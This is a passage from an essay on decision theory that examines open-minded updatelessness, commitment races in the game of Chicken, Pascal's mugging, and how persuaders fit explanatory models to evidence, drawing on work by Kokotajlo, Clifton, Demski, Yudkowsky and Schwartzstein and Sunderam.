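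How much this protects her depends on how broadly she had been thinking. If her list already includes "someone binds himself to hurt me unless I give in", the threat to the boat only splits that entry into more specific ones, and under reverse Bayesianism their total weight need not change. If she had thought only of threats to her house and her car, the threat to the boat is a new entry and needs a weight.

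A careful agent would presumably have the broad entry, but some commitments that matter in a race don't look like threats beforehand. In Kokotajlo's original post, two AI systems went to war because each had resolved to punish bullies and they disagreed about what counted as bullying. An agent could have a well-considered entry for extortion and still have none for a counterpart that sincerely regards an ordinary offer as an insult.

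Kokotajlo found it plausible that priors are harder to influence, but wanted to see in detail how much of the problem this solved. His guess was "certainly not all of it".

### Would full awareness have been any better?

The first reply to Kokotajlo was that this kind of exploitation might not be objectionable, because a fully aware Alice would also have swerved and lost to normal opponents.

Kokotajlo thought this would excuse ordinary extortion as well. Someone learns that you give in to threats, so he threatens you and you give in. If you had known from the beginning that he would threaten you, you would have wanted to give in then too, but he has still exploited you.

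Clifton answered that he had meant something weaker. He was imagining an Alice who had known that crazy opponents were possible, not one who had been sure from the start that her opponent would dare. The difference matters in the boat example, because an Alice who was certain she faced a fanatic would pay, while one who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of it would refuse and would rarely be threatened.

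He then asked whether Kokotajlo objected to a fully aware agent ever swerving, or to an open-minded agent swerving after its awareness grows. An agent that never swerves has to drive into its opponent even when it is nearly certain that the opponent is crazy. And once an open-minded agent's awareness has grown, it uses exactly the prior that a fully aware agent would have used, so it is hard to see why only one of them is making a mistake.

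This is a good answer to what Alice should do once she has the prior, but Kokotajlo's worry about a race is about what other people do because they expect her to revise it. If a fully aware Alice gives fanatics a tenth of the weight, an opportunist has no reason to threaten her, because threats can't raise that figure. An open-minded Alice who has never heard of fanatics might settle on a tenth or on a half, so an opportunist may think a threat is worth trying. Two agents who end up with the same prior can therefore attract very different numbers of threats along the way.

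Clifton's second answer to these incentives is that others have a reason to show an open-minded agent only what it would have wanted to know at the outset. This is not true of an agent that updates on evidence. If Alice updated on everything she saw, a normal opponent could profit just by daring, and she would be better off not seeing it. If she is open-minded, he has to show her a possibility that belonged in her prior anyway.

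This fails in the previous section's case because Alice badly overestimates how many opponents are crazy, but it can also fail when she gets every probability right.

### Telling Alice about one kind of driver and not another

To test Clifton's second answer, we construct an example that adds a third type of opponent to Chicken, the bluffer, who dares regardless of Alice's policy but swerves at the last moment if she drives on. With full awareness, Alice would assign the probabilities below, which we assume match the real mix of opponents.

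| Opponent | Probability | Alice's payoff if she always dares | Alice's payoff if she swerves when he dares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60% | 0 | −1 |
| Crazy | 8% | −10 | −1 |
| Bluffer | 32% | 0 | −1 |

Always daring is worth 0.08 × (−10) = −0.8, and swerving is worth −1. A fully aware Alice should dare.

Suppose that Alice starts out aware only of normal opponents. A normal opponent dares, and she correctly realizes that some drivers never give way. Nobody mentions bluffers, and she doesn't think of them. She divides her probability between the two types she knows about, in the same 60 to 8 ratio they would have with full awareness, so the crazy type gets 8/68, or about 11.8 percent. Daring now seems to be worth about −1.18, so she swerves.

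A true discovery has moved her away from the policy she would have chosen with full awareness. Before it, she was going to dare, which happened to be right. She now does worse by 0.2 per game on average, because she saves 9 against the 8 percent of opponents who are crazy but loses 1 against the other 92 percent. Her estimate of 11.8 percent is the correct probability that an opponent is crazy given that he is not a bluffer. If she later thought of bluffers, reverse Bayesianism would bring it down to 8 percent.

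The normal opponent has an incentive to make Alice aware of the crazy type and to keep quiet about bluffers. Alice would have been happy to learn about both types together at the outset, although it would not have changed what she did. Learning about only the crazy type makes her worse off, even when judged by the prior she would have with full awareness.

Clifton wrote that the right standard is what is best according to the agent's "fully-aware prior". In the original game, Alice reaches that prior as soon as she thinks of the crazy type, because there is nothing else to discover. A real agent becomes more aware with each discovery but never fully aware, and the next discovery may reverse its decision. If the other side chooses the order of the discoveries, it can stop once it likes the agent's policy.

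The effect is limited in this game. With 32 percent bluffers, Alice swerves by mistake only if between 6.8 and 10 percent of opponents are crazy. Below that range she dares even when she is only partly aware of the possible types, and above it she should swerve anyway. Her average loss is always smaller than the share of bluffers. But the game has only one missing type and modest payoffs.

Another of Clifton's comments, from a discussion of updatelessness and evidential decision theory, suggests a way to soften the problem. He was sympathetic to the principle that an agent should maximize its own expectation of an ideal agent's expected utilities. Under this principle, Alice would act on her best guess of what she would conclude if she knew about every type of driver, including those she still hasn't thought of, rather than simply on 11.8 percent. Clifton admitted that it is very unclear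 how to form such beliefs. Since 11.8 percent is so close to the threshold, a small allowance for missing types could put her on either side of it.

### Threats that an agent works out for itself

Kokotajlo had another reason to call the reconstructed prior "fishy". Alice has to set aside what she has observed and keep what she has understood, and he doubted that the two can be separated so cleanly.

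Suppose a computer program drives the other car, and Alice reads its code and works out that it will dare. She has derived this much as she might derive a digit of pi, without seeing anything happen on the road. If her reconstructed prior treats the result as certain, she will swerve, which gives anyone writing such a program a reason to make it dare. If her prior doesn't, she has to decide how probable she should have thought the result before she derived it.

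The reply gave a similar case, in which an agent first thinks of a mathematical statement at the same moment it learns a proof of it. Open-minded updatelessness tells the agent to use the probability it would have assigned to the statement at the outset. The reply acknowledged that nobody knows how to set such probabilities, but described this as a difficulty for every decision theory that needs them.

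That is a fair defense of open-mindedness against its rivals, but it does not solve the race. Kokotajlo recalled writing his 2019 post after realizing that going updateless would not be enough. Agents do not see all the consequences of what they know, so they have to build up their hypotheses gradually, and they can race one another while they do.

Clifton replied that open-mindedness is meant to handle, at least in part, the gradual building up of hypotheses. Kokotajlo agreed that ignoring empirical evidence probably makes races somewhat less bad, and that EA-OMU is probably better than doing whatever has the best expected consequences at each moment. He wished he understood the situation well enough to explain why.

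### Commitments that an agent can take back

Dagon objected to open-mindedness on different grounds, arguing that in the standard version of Chicken, any way of revoking a commitment loses value. Suppose Alice thinks the odds are 1,000 to 1 that her opponent is rational and that she is committing first. Even if she is certain to crash otherwise, her expected loss from committing to dare is only about 0.01 per game. If she can revoke the commitment, an opponent who commits in the meantime can make her swerve, and she loses 1. Dagon accepted that revoking might be useful in other games, such as one where the players value compromise, or one that tests who gives way after each learns that the other has committed.

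Open-mindedness makes commitments revocable. Another commenter, who approved of the view, summarized it as "you don't actually get to commit your future-self to things". The agent instead does whatever it would have committed itself to under its reconstructed prior. The commenter compared this idea to the philosopher Chris Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences*. As the commenter remembered that paper, an agent estimates its initial probabilities and then acts on the plan with the highest expected utility according to them.

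The authors accepted that an open-minded Alice sometimes loses to exploiters, but denied that she loses expected value in the sense that matters. Dagon would have her weigh the risk of meeting a crazy opponent once, when she commits, using the odds she believes at the time, whereas the authors would have her judge the commitment again later, when she is aware of more possibilities.

Dagon thought the second approach was cheating, because Alice can't use information she doesn't have yet. She can only be more cautious, which just means starting with different probabilities. This remark led the authors to recommend a catch-all. They added that its effect depends on what Alice expects to happen if it is true.

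A catch-all changes her choice only if it is large. Suppose she reserves a probability k for opponents she hasn't thought of, and expects a share x of them to crash into her if she dares and the rest to behave like normal ones. Daring is then worth −10kx, so she would swerve only if kx were greater than 1/10. If she reserves 5 percent, she will commit to daring even if she expects every unknown opponent to crash into her, whereas at 20 percent she will hold back only if she expects more than half of them to.

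A catch-all could also help her when someone tells her only part of the truth. Suppose she had reserved 40 percent for unknown opponents. When she learns of the crazy type, she correctly moves 8 points to it and leaves 32 in reserve. Daring is now worth −0.8 − 3.2x, so she makes the right choice if she expects fewer than one in sixteen of the remaining unknown opponents to hit her. In the example none of them would, because they are all bluffers. But she has learned that the first unknown type crashes into people every time, so she could reasonably expect worse of the others.

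### Giving in only some of the time

Alice could try to escape all of this by resolving never to give in to a threat, but her resolution is also a commitment, and the other side can make one too. Clifton made the same point when another commenter linked Mao Zedong's defiance of nuclear threats to functional decision theory. He asked why Mao's adversaries couldn't coerce him by committing to their threats, using the same principles that let him deter threats by convincing people he would not give in. Clifton thought that ordinary game theory explained whatever deterrence there was. Once people believe that someone won't give in, they no longer gain by committing to threaten him.

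A familiar alternative, which the original model leaves out, is to give in most of the time but refuse often enough that the other side doesn't gain by threatening. To add it, suppose that a normal predictor's payoffs mirror Alice's, so he loses 1 if he swerves when she dares and 10 if they crash. Suppose also that he can foresee the probability that she will drive on after a dare, but not whether she actually will.

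If Alice drives on 11 percent of the time, a normal predictor loses 1.1 on average by daring. He prefers to swerve and lose 1. Against a crazy opponent, Alice gets

0.89 × (−1) + 0.11 × (−10) = −1.99,

so the policy is worth −1.99p overall. If p is 1/5, that is about −0.4, compared with −1 for always swerving and −2 for always daring. And no normal predictor gains by making her think of the crazy type. For values of p between about 1/10 and 1/2, she therefore doesn't have to choose between the best policy and an unexploitable one.

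This also helps with the bluffers. Under the full set of probabilities, driving on 11 percent of the time is worth about −0.44 to Alice, compared with −0.8 for always daring. If she had heard only of the crazy type, she would choose the same 11 percent, because in both cases her best choice is roughly the lowest probability that deters a normal opponent. Her opponent therefore no longer gains by telling her only about the crazy type, although bluffers who dare still profit 89 percent of the time.

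The remedy fails if p is well above 1/2, because she then does better to swerve every time, and a normal predictor can frighten her as before. This happens, for example, if she considers two kinds of reckless driver and gives them a combined probability of 2/3. The remedy also requires her to know how much her opponent would lose in a crash. If he would lose only 5, she has to drive on more than a fifth of the time to deter him, so an opponent could instead make her wonder whether he minds crashing as much as she had assumed.

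### Yielding to reasons and not to threats

Before the 2023 post, Clifton had suggested to Kokotajlo (*All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*) that an agent could commit to a procedure instead of a demand. When the agent met a bargaining partner, the two would use some protocol to agree on a model of the world, then apply a bargaining solution such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The agent could keep learning in the meantime, since the commitment would not depend on what the agent believed when making it.

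Kokotajlo thought this might be reasonable but wondered about otherwise cooperative partners that didn't want to agree on a model. He also said he was "still feeling burned" by commitments that had seemed good and turned out to be dangerous. Clifton then proposed that the agent follow the procedure unless its counterpart gave reasons that convinced a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that generates and examines arguments. He said he was not sure how to build this.

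Kokotajlo liked the idea, provided the module was not itself "a coward or bully". It should reason about universal principles and the solutions that separate parties would naturally converge on. It should not choose whichever option has the best expected outcome given the agent's current probabilities, because a threat works by changing which option that is.

Such a module would respond differently to the stranger and to someone who tells Alice that her boat has a leak. Both give her a reason to spend money, but the stranger's reason exists only because he created it to make her pay. The predictor in Chicken is harder to classify. When he dares, he brings crazy drivers to Alice's attention, but those drivers exist whether or not he dares. A module that ignored the dare because of his motive would also ignore the fact that there are crazy drivers on the road.

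Some later work tries to limit the damage when commitments clash. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), a post that Macé and Clifton both contributed to, is about changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. For example, two drivers might agree to play Chicken in bumper cars, provided each drove exactly as he would have in a real car. This agreement would be hard to enforce, because a less harmful crash gives both drivers more reason not to swerve.

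## Invented possibilities with enormous stakes

The opportunist who threatened Alice's boat could really have sunk it, but the boat was the most he could take from her. Someone who makes up a danger can name any loss he likes, and the bigger the loss, the less she has to believe him for giving in to seem worthwhile.

Suppose giving in costs Alice 1 unit of utility, and a stranger tells her that refusing will cost her L. If she gives his story a weight of w, refusing has an expected cost of wL. Her policy flips from refusing to giving in once

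wL > 1, or w > 1/L.

The thresholds of 1/10 in Chicken and 1/4 for the oil tank both come from this formula. If the buyer of the house had invented a soil contamination problem that would take $300,000 off the price, instead of the tank's $60,000, a weight of 1/20 would have been enough.

### Five dollars or else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, gave an extreme example of this in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, while 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

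Hardly anyone would pay, but it is hard to find a rule for setting w that explains why not. Yudkowsky considered Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write it as a computer program. Twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stranger can make the stakes enormous without adding many bits to his story. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow such a rule mechanically would let tiny differences between tiny probabilities override everything else.

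His follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), shows where the penalty stops working. If the stranger promises to save a googol lives (10^100), Alice can answer that his story takes more than 332 bits to spell out, so its probability is below 1 in 10^100. If he promises to save a googolplex lives (a 1 followed by a googol zeros), the same answer works only if the story is around a googol bits long, and it is far shorter than that.

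*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gets a similar result with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its contents, or 100 livres, the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, or 20,000 livres, Pascal sensibly replies that he trusts the larger promise much less.

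The mugger then claims to have magic powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger waits for this answer before offering 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days minus the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

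Pascal gave up a good defense when he quoted a single probability for every possible promise, because this fixed w and let the mugger choose L. According to Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the philosopher Peter Baumann objected to this step in a reply published the same year. Yudkowsky objected instead that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the deeper problem, because Yudkowsky would have given the mugger's powers a probability below 1 in 10^18. With a number like 3↑↑↑3, an agent using Solomonoff induction is vulnerable even if it hears the number before assigning a probability.

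Gwern distinguishes between weights that fall more slowly than the stakes rise, those that fall at the same rate, and those that fall faster. The table gives some examples. Alice gives in wherever wL is above 1.

| Weight of the story | wL if L is a thousand | wL if L is a billion | wL if L is a quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million, whatever L is | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 1/(1,000√L) | 0.03 | 32 | 32,000 |
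| 1/(2L) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/L² | 0.001 | one billionth | one quadrillionth |

In the top two rows, the stranger wins by naming a bigger number. To prevent this, the weight w has to fall at least as fast as 1/L. The weight also has to start low enough, because she would give in every time if it were 2/L.

### Limits on how much can be at stake

Alice could instead hold that L has an upper limit. If no loss can be worse for her than B, she can refuse every story whose weight is below 1/B. Gwern imagines an agent that can value at most 20 billion units and that gives a mugger a 1 in a quadrillion chance of delivering 100 quadrillion. The limit reduces the value of the promise from 100 units to at most 0.00002 units.

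Many decision theorists want such a limit anyway, because of problems like the St. Petersburg game. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains that a one-half chance of playing the game also has infinite expected value, so expected value gives no reason to prefer playing for certain. Other theorists allow unlimited utilities but no longer try to assign such gambles a numerical value.

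Neel Krishnaswami, who commented on Yudkowsky's post, cited a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee. It shows that if an agent has unlimited utilities and thinks infinitely many states of the world are possible, someone can always construct a set of bets that the agent will accept and that together are certain to lose it money. Krishnaswami thought the agent could limit its utilities without losing anything, by replacing each utility u (zero or more) with u/(u + 1), which never reaches 1 and keeps all outcomes in the same order. But this changes which gambles the agent prefers. Before the change, it would prefer an even chance of a utility of 3 or 0 (worth 1.5) to a certain utility of 1. After the change, the gamble is worth 0.375 and the certain outcome 0.5, so it prefers the certain outcome.

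Yudkowsky didn't think the St. Petersburg game required a limit on how much an agent can care about, because no casino has infinite money to pay out. Gwern objects that an immortal agent that had reached such a limit would have no reason to do anything more, even eat. Where to set the limit is also unclear, since the mugging still works if it is too high, and the agent stops caring about the difference between a large disaster and a much larger one if it is too low. A limit would do little for the house seller anyway, because $300,000 is well within what she can reasonably care about.

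Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a rule that lets Alice refuse to pay without imposing a limit. The rule forbids an option only if another stochastically dominates it, meaning that the other is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Tarsney shows that if an agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of what she does, this rule reproduces most of the sensible results of expected-value reasoning. But it does not require her to take an option whose advantage depends on a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff, so Alice may either pay the stranger or refuse.

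Treating very small probabilities as zero is worse. Gwern describes a friend who ignores any probability of 1/20 or less. You offer to roll a twenty-sided die, paying him a penny for anything from 1 to 19 and collecting a fortune from him on a 20. He treats a 20 as impossible, so he keeps playing until you own everything he has. Lowering the cutoff doesn't protect him, because you can use a die with more sides.

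### Believing bigger claims less

The economist Robin Hanson suggested in the comments that Alice should doubt the stranger more as the number of victims grows, because if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, hardly any of them can have sole control over what happens to all the others. Before looking at any evidence, Alice should therefore put the chance that she controls the fate of N people at roughly 1/N. If L is proportional to the number of victims, w then falls as fast as 1/L.

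Hanson's argument is about how rarely anyone has that much power over others. It does not assume that terrible things are unlikely. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They could not dismiss the possibility on the grounds that it would kill too many people.

Commenters soon reworded the threat so that the stranger would create an even larger number of suffering pigs, or kill a single giant mind that mattered as much as 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Alice could hardly have expected to be one of the pigs. Yudkowsky later restated the argument in terms of causes and effects instead of people, so that it would be just as surprising for one event to control the fate of that many pigs.

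A more serious worry is that Alice might become impossible to convince. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger responds to a refusal by tearing open the sky and offering to rearrange the planets. If Alice started with a one in a googolplex probability that the stranger was telling the truth, she would need around a googol bits of evidence, and her eyes send her brain only about a million bits a second. Yudkowsky then imagines a physicist who rejects a simple theory that fits all the data on dark energy, because it implies that humanity could one day create a googolplex people and that people alive now can therefore affect them all.

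Gwern raised a similar objection about global warming. Fixing it could affect trillions of future people, so the penalty seems to make humanity's chance of doing anything about it one in trillions. But evidence can easily overcome a penalty of that size. Yudkowsky calculated that even a starting probability of 10^−68 needs about 226 bits of evidence. Overcoming the penalty becomes difficult when the stakes involve numbers like a googolplex.

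Even for those numbers, Alice can count the hole in the sky as evidence. Suppose it is a billion times more likely to appear if the stranger is telling the truth than if he is lying. Her probability then rises from 1/N to about a billion/N, and paying has an expected value of about a billion lives, whatever N is. She pays while remaining almost certain that he is lying. This is odd, but it protects her well against a fabricator, who gains nothing by naming a bigger number and has to produce evidence. Instead of producing new evidence, a fabricator might tell a story that fits the evidence she already has.

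Yudkowsky found this solution suspiciously clever. If the sky really opened, he would conclude that something was wrong with his prior and rethink it. His mugger tries to exploit this by arguing that no human experience could favor the story by more than about 10^(10^26) to 1, so if a hole in the sky would persuade Yudkowsky, he must already give the story a probability of at least 1 in 10^(10^26). With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, that probability is more than enough to justify paying. Yudkowsky refuses and accepts that he is being inconsistent. He replies that a reasoner with limited computing power can discover that it set a prior badly, but the mugger has to show it the evidence: "you can't just ask me to imagine it." Under EA-OMU, asking an agent to imagine it can be enough.

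A stranger can also exploit a weight that falls exactly as fast as 1/L. Gwern prefers this rate because it treats one demand for $20 and 2,000 demands for a penny alike. But with a weight of 1/(2L), every story is worth half a unit, so Alice refuses a demand for 1 and agrees to a demand for 0.4. The stranger can ask for 0.4 and come back tomorrow with another story. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, a man who won't pay five dollars agrees to pay a penny for a promise to save 1/500 as many lives. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to combine Hanson's penalty with the one for complexity, which makes wL tiny for any story that takes many bits to describe.

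### What if paying is what kills them?

Several commenters asked why Alice should expect refusing to be more dangerous than paying, since the stranger might kill everyone because she paid. Similarly, typing QWERTYUIOP might cause a catastrophe in some world outside ours, but it might equally prevent one, and nobody worries about it.

On this view, w should be the probability of the loss if she refuses minus its probability if she pays. If the two probabilities are equal, w is zero and L no longer matters.

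Yudkowsky replied that nothing makes the two probabilities exactly equal. People carry out their threats somewhat more often than they do the opposite, so the stranger's words are at least weak evidence. If the probabilities differ by only 10^−31 and L is 10^40, refusing still has an expected loss of a billion. The difference could also favor refusing, but then Alice would be doing the right thing for a ridiculous reason, and the next story could lead her to give in.

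Opposite possibilities cancel out more convincingly when nobody has chosen which one to present. Alice has no more reason to think that typing QWERTYUIOP is dangerous than that it is helpful. But the stranger has told her only the version in which she should pay him. She can think of the opposite version herself, but she still has to decide how much less weight it deserves.

### A reputation for paying

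Another reply is that paying one mugger attracts more. Suppose a reputation for paying would bring Alice n demands, each costing 1, and let w be the chance that one of them is genuine. Paying them all is then worthwhile only if wL > n. If L is 1,000, the chance Alice needs before paying rises from 1/1,000 for a single demand to 1/20 for 50 demands. This helps protect her against inventions of an ordinary size, but a fabricator who can name any number can offset the higher threshold by making L fifty times larger.

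One commenter gave a stronger version, in which paying liars would interfere with Alice's response to a real threat of the same size. For example, if she gave all her money to people with made-up stories, she would have nothing left for someone who could carry out the threat. L is then on both sides of the comparison, so a large L is no longer enough to make her pay. She still has to compare two tiny probabilities, as in the previous argument, but she now has a reason to expect the comparison to favor refusing, because there must be vastly more liars than people with magic powers.

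Refusing could also deter a stranger who does have the powers, if he is an opportunist like the one who threatened her boat. Only a fanatic would go ahead anyway. This lowers w, but the stranger can say he is a fanatic, which makes his story only slightly longer.

Another commenter, however, argued that if a trustworthy AI had taken all these effects into account and still favored paying, it would be right to pay.

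### Lizards who reward the wrong policy

An agent can run into the same problem without meeting a mugger. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski considers an updateless agent whose prior gives it a 50 percent chance of ending up in "Lizard World" instead of on Earth. The lizards greatly reward agents whose policy is to update on evidence in the ordinary way. They check what the agent would do on Earth as well as what it does in Lizard World.

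On Earth, the agent plays counterfactual mugging, the coin game in which being someone who pays is worth $450 before the toss. An agent that updates refuses, so the lizards reward refusing. If Lizard World has a prior probability of w and the reward is R, the updateless agent refuses on Earth whenever

wR > (1 − w) × $450.

At w = 1/2, any reward above $450 is enough. At w = one in a million, the reward has to be about $450 million, but someone who invents the lizards can also invent a reward that large.

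Suppose the agent then sees that it is on Earth. An ordinary Bayesian's probability for Lizard World falls to nearly zero, so the reward no longer affects its decision. The updateless agent also sees that it is on Earth, but it chose its policy from the prior, in which Lizard World still has its original weight. It therefore keeps refusing the predictor for the sake of the Lizard World reward, even though it knows it will never meet the lizards.

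Evidence is more useful to an updateless agent with the mugger than with the lizards. The agent can plan to pay the mugger only if the sky opens, which makes no difference in worlds where the sky stays closed. But the reward in the lizards' world depends on what the agent would do on Earth, so the agent's plan for Earth affects both worlds.

Ordinary Bayesians have a version of this problem too. Nothing they see during their lives will count against the hypothesis that a god rewards people after death for never eating apples and otherwise leaves the world alone. Demski acknowledged this but thought updateless agents were considerably worse off. An ordinary Bayesian can learn from evidence, and its designers can correct its estimates by giving it feedback, but neither changes the weight that an updateless agent's prior gives to Lizard World. A prior that favors simple hypotheses might not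 rule out Lizard World either, because its description need not be especially long.

One commenter doubted this would often matter, because for every world that rewards a policy there might be another that punishes it. The agent's behavior would change only if one kind outweighed the other. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he did not expect all of these effects to cancel out. He still thought an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably be influenced more, in many situations, by imaginary worlds than by what it knew about its own world.

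Demski hopes to justify ignoring Lizard World as "too greedy" by using the bargaining between hypotheses that he later modeled in *Geometric UDT*. In his example, an agent with $500 can pay $100 up to five times, and each payment earns it $10,000 in the branch where the coin landed the other way. An agent that maximizes expected value pays all five times. An agent that maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches pays twice, which gives $20,500 × $300. The size of the prize hardly matters. The second agent would pay only twice even if each payment earned $1 million, because a larger prize in one branch does not make up for leaving the other with nothing. Demski left open whether this would solve the Lizard World problem.

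He was writing about strange hypotheses already in a broad prior, not ones an adversary supplies. An adversary could make things worse for an open-minded agent that had never thought of lizards by telling it about lizards that reward refusing but not about those that punish refusing.

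## Explanations fitted to evidence the listener already has

A stranger who invents a danger has to name huge stakes because nothing Alice has seen supports his story. If a story explains something she has already noticed, ordinary stakes can be enough.

Suppose this time that the woman selling her house knows about buried oil tanks and puts the chance that she has one at 2 percent. Grass won't grow on one patch of her lawn, but she has never thought much about it, since lawns have bare patches for all sorts of reasons. The buyer tells her that old tanks leak and that the oil kills the grass above them. It had never occurred to her that a tank might explain the patch.

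*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents a theory of this kind of persuasion. In the theory, a model assigns a probability to the known data in each possible state of the world. The persuader proposes a model but adds no data. The listener adopts the proposed model if it makes the data at least as probable as her default does, the default being the model she would otherwise have used. She then uses the adopted model to update her beliefs.

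### How far a story can move someone

The fit of a model m is the probability it gives the data h, averaged over the possible states s using the listener's prior:

Fit(m) = Σ P(h | s, m) × P(s).

By default, the seller believes that one lawn in four has a patch like hers, whether or not there is a tank, so the fit of her default explanation is 0.25. Suppose the buyer claims that only a leaking tank kills grass that way. The patch is then certain if there is a tank and impossible if there isn't, so the fit of his explanation is 1 × 0.02 + 0 × 0.98 = 0.02. She rejects it because it makes the patch much less likely than her own explanation does.

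To match 0.25, the buyer must admit that patches have other causes. His best story is that a tank always leaves a patch, and that about 23.5 percent of lawns without a tank also have a patch. The fit is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.235, or 0.25. She adopts the story, and her probability for a tank rises to 0.02/0.25, or 8 percent.

No other story would get him further. Once she adopts a model m, her belief in a state s is

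P(s | h, m) = P(h | s, m) × P(s) / Fit(m).

P(h | s, m) cannot be more than 1, and Fit(m) cannot be less than the fit of her default, or she would have rejected the model. Therefore

P(s | h, m) ≤ P(s) / Fit(default).

With a prior of 2 percent, the limit works out as follows.

| Probability of the patch under her default | Highest probability of a tank the buyer can persuade her of |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% |
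| 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.08 | 25% |
| 0.04 | 50% |
| 0.02 or less | 100% |

She prefers the $385,000 offer once the probability of a tank exceeds 1/4, so the buyer needs a patch she would have expected on fewer than 8 percent of lawns.

The limit also depends on the listener, so a persuader does better with a separate story for each one. In an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, a broker wants Pat and Oscar to invest in a fund that did well last year. Each will invest if he thinks the fund is more likely good than bad. Pat starts with a 20 percent belief that the fund is good, and his default gives last year's result a probability of 35 percent, so the broker can raise his belief as high as 57 percent. Oscar starts at 40 percent and his default gives the result a probability of 64 percent, so she can raise his to 62.5 percent. But Oscar will only accept a story in which at least 40 percent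 of bad funds also do well, and that story leaves Pat at 38 percent. The broker can therefore persuade both men only by pitching to them separately.

### When the listener has no explanation of her own

The limit disappears when the default gives the data a probability no higher than the listener's prior for the state. Suppose the patch is a neat rectangle the size of a tank, which the seller would have expected on one lawn in a hundred. The claim that only a tank could cause it has a fit of 0.02, which is higher than the 0.01 from her default, so she becomes certain that she has a tank.

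An agent most wants a new explanation when it has just seen something that was nearly impossible on its own account. By this rule, it will then accept almost any explanation. Alice was in that position when she saw a dare she had been sure would never come.

Such data are also more common than they sound, because any detailed record is improbable. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor begins by treating all success rates as equally likely. Under the true model, in which the success rate never changes, the sixth startup should succeed with probability 57 percent, but the exact sequence of results has a probability of only 1.7 percent. A persuader says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count toward the forecast. This story raises the probability of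 the sequence to 8.3 percent and the forecast to 80 percent. The investor started with the true model but adopts the persuader's story because it fits the record five times better.

If the investor is willing to consider any model, the persuader can raise her estimate of the entrepreneur's chance of success to 99 percent. The persuader does this by claiming, absurdly, that an entrepreneur with a success rate above about 98 percent was bound to fail twice and then succeed three times, and that nobody else could have had this record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam agree that real listeners are not that open, but fit alone does not rule the story out.

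More data help the persuader when the listener can interpret them in several ways, because a longer record is less probable under any default explanation and has more places where something might have changed. Data that the listener will interpret in only one way make persuasion harder, and enough of them make it impossible.

Later evidence can also undermine a story that somebody fitted to the past. In the business bestseller *Good to Great*, Jim Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years and looked for what had made them great. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a lasting change in the companies' average returns explained the share prices eight times better than a constant average did. When they added nearly 20 years of later prices, the lasting change explained the prices 25 percent worse than the constant average.

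A listener might therefore insist on hearing the persuader's interpretation before the data come in. Aina studies a persuader who has to speak before he knows what the listener will observe. He can still benefit by offering several interpretations for her to choose from once she sees the data.

### Would a real listener be this easy?

The theory assumes that the listener cannot come up with models herself. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) compares finding a persuasive model to finding a mathematical proof, which is much harder than checking one, and this comparison makes the assumption more plausible. Once someone suggests leaking oil, the seller can easily see that it would explain the patch, even though she had lived with the patch for years without thinking of oil.

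The other assumptions are harder to accept. The listener ignores the persuader's motives and the fact that he chose the story after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider a skeptic who demands a better fit from a biased persuader. If the seller required the buyer's story to fit twice as well as her own, for example, the limit of 8 percent would fall to 4 percent. But she would be just as hard to convince if the buyer were right about the tank.

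The paper also covers a listener who averages the models instead of choosing one. If the seller weights each model by its fit, the claim that only a tank could cause the rectangle gets twice the weight of her default model. She ends up about 67 percent sure that there is a tank instead of 100 percent, which is still far more than the buyer needs.

In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), the persuader can go beyond the known data by revealing another variable. He discredits the listener's account of what causes what and then offers a replacement. If he is right about the causal link and has enough variables to draw on, he can always convince her. To deceive her about the link's direction, he needs her existing data to be consistent with causation running either way.

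### The prior that the limit takes for granted

This theory is about ordinary beliefs, which change with the evidence, so it applies to a reconstructed prior only by analogy. An updateless seller would make the same decision about the offer as an ordinary seller, because nobody is predicting her plan. The difference matters in Chicken, because if Alice already knows about crazy opponents, she keeps her prior when she sees a dare.

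A bigger problem with relying on the limit is that it is a multiple of the listener's prior, which the theory assumes the persuader cannot change. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that if he could propose the prior as well as the model, he could induce any belief in a listener willing to consider his proposals. The seller in this section had already settled on 2 percent, but an open-minded seller who has only just heard of oil tanks has to work out that figure, possibly while the buyer is still talking.

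She could easily let the patch influence it. Suppose she thinks a tank explains the patch so well that she should have put the chance of one at 8 percent all along. If she then treats the patch as evidence, using the same story as before, she arrives at

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.235) = 27 percent,

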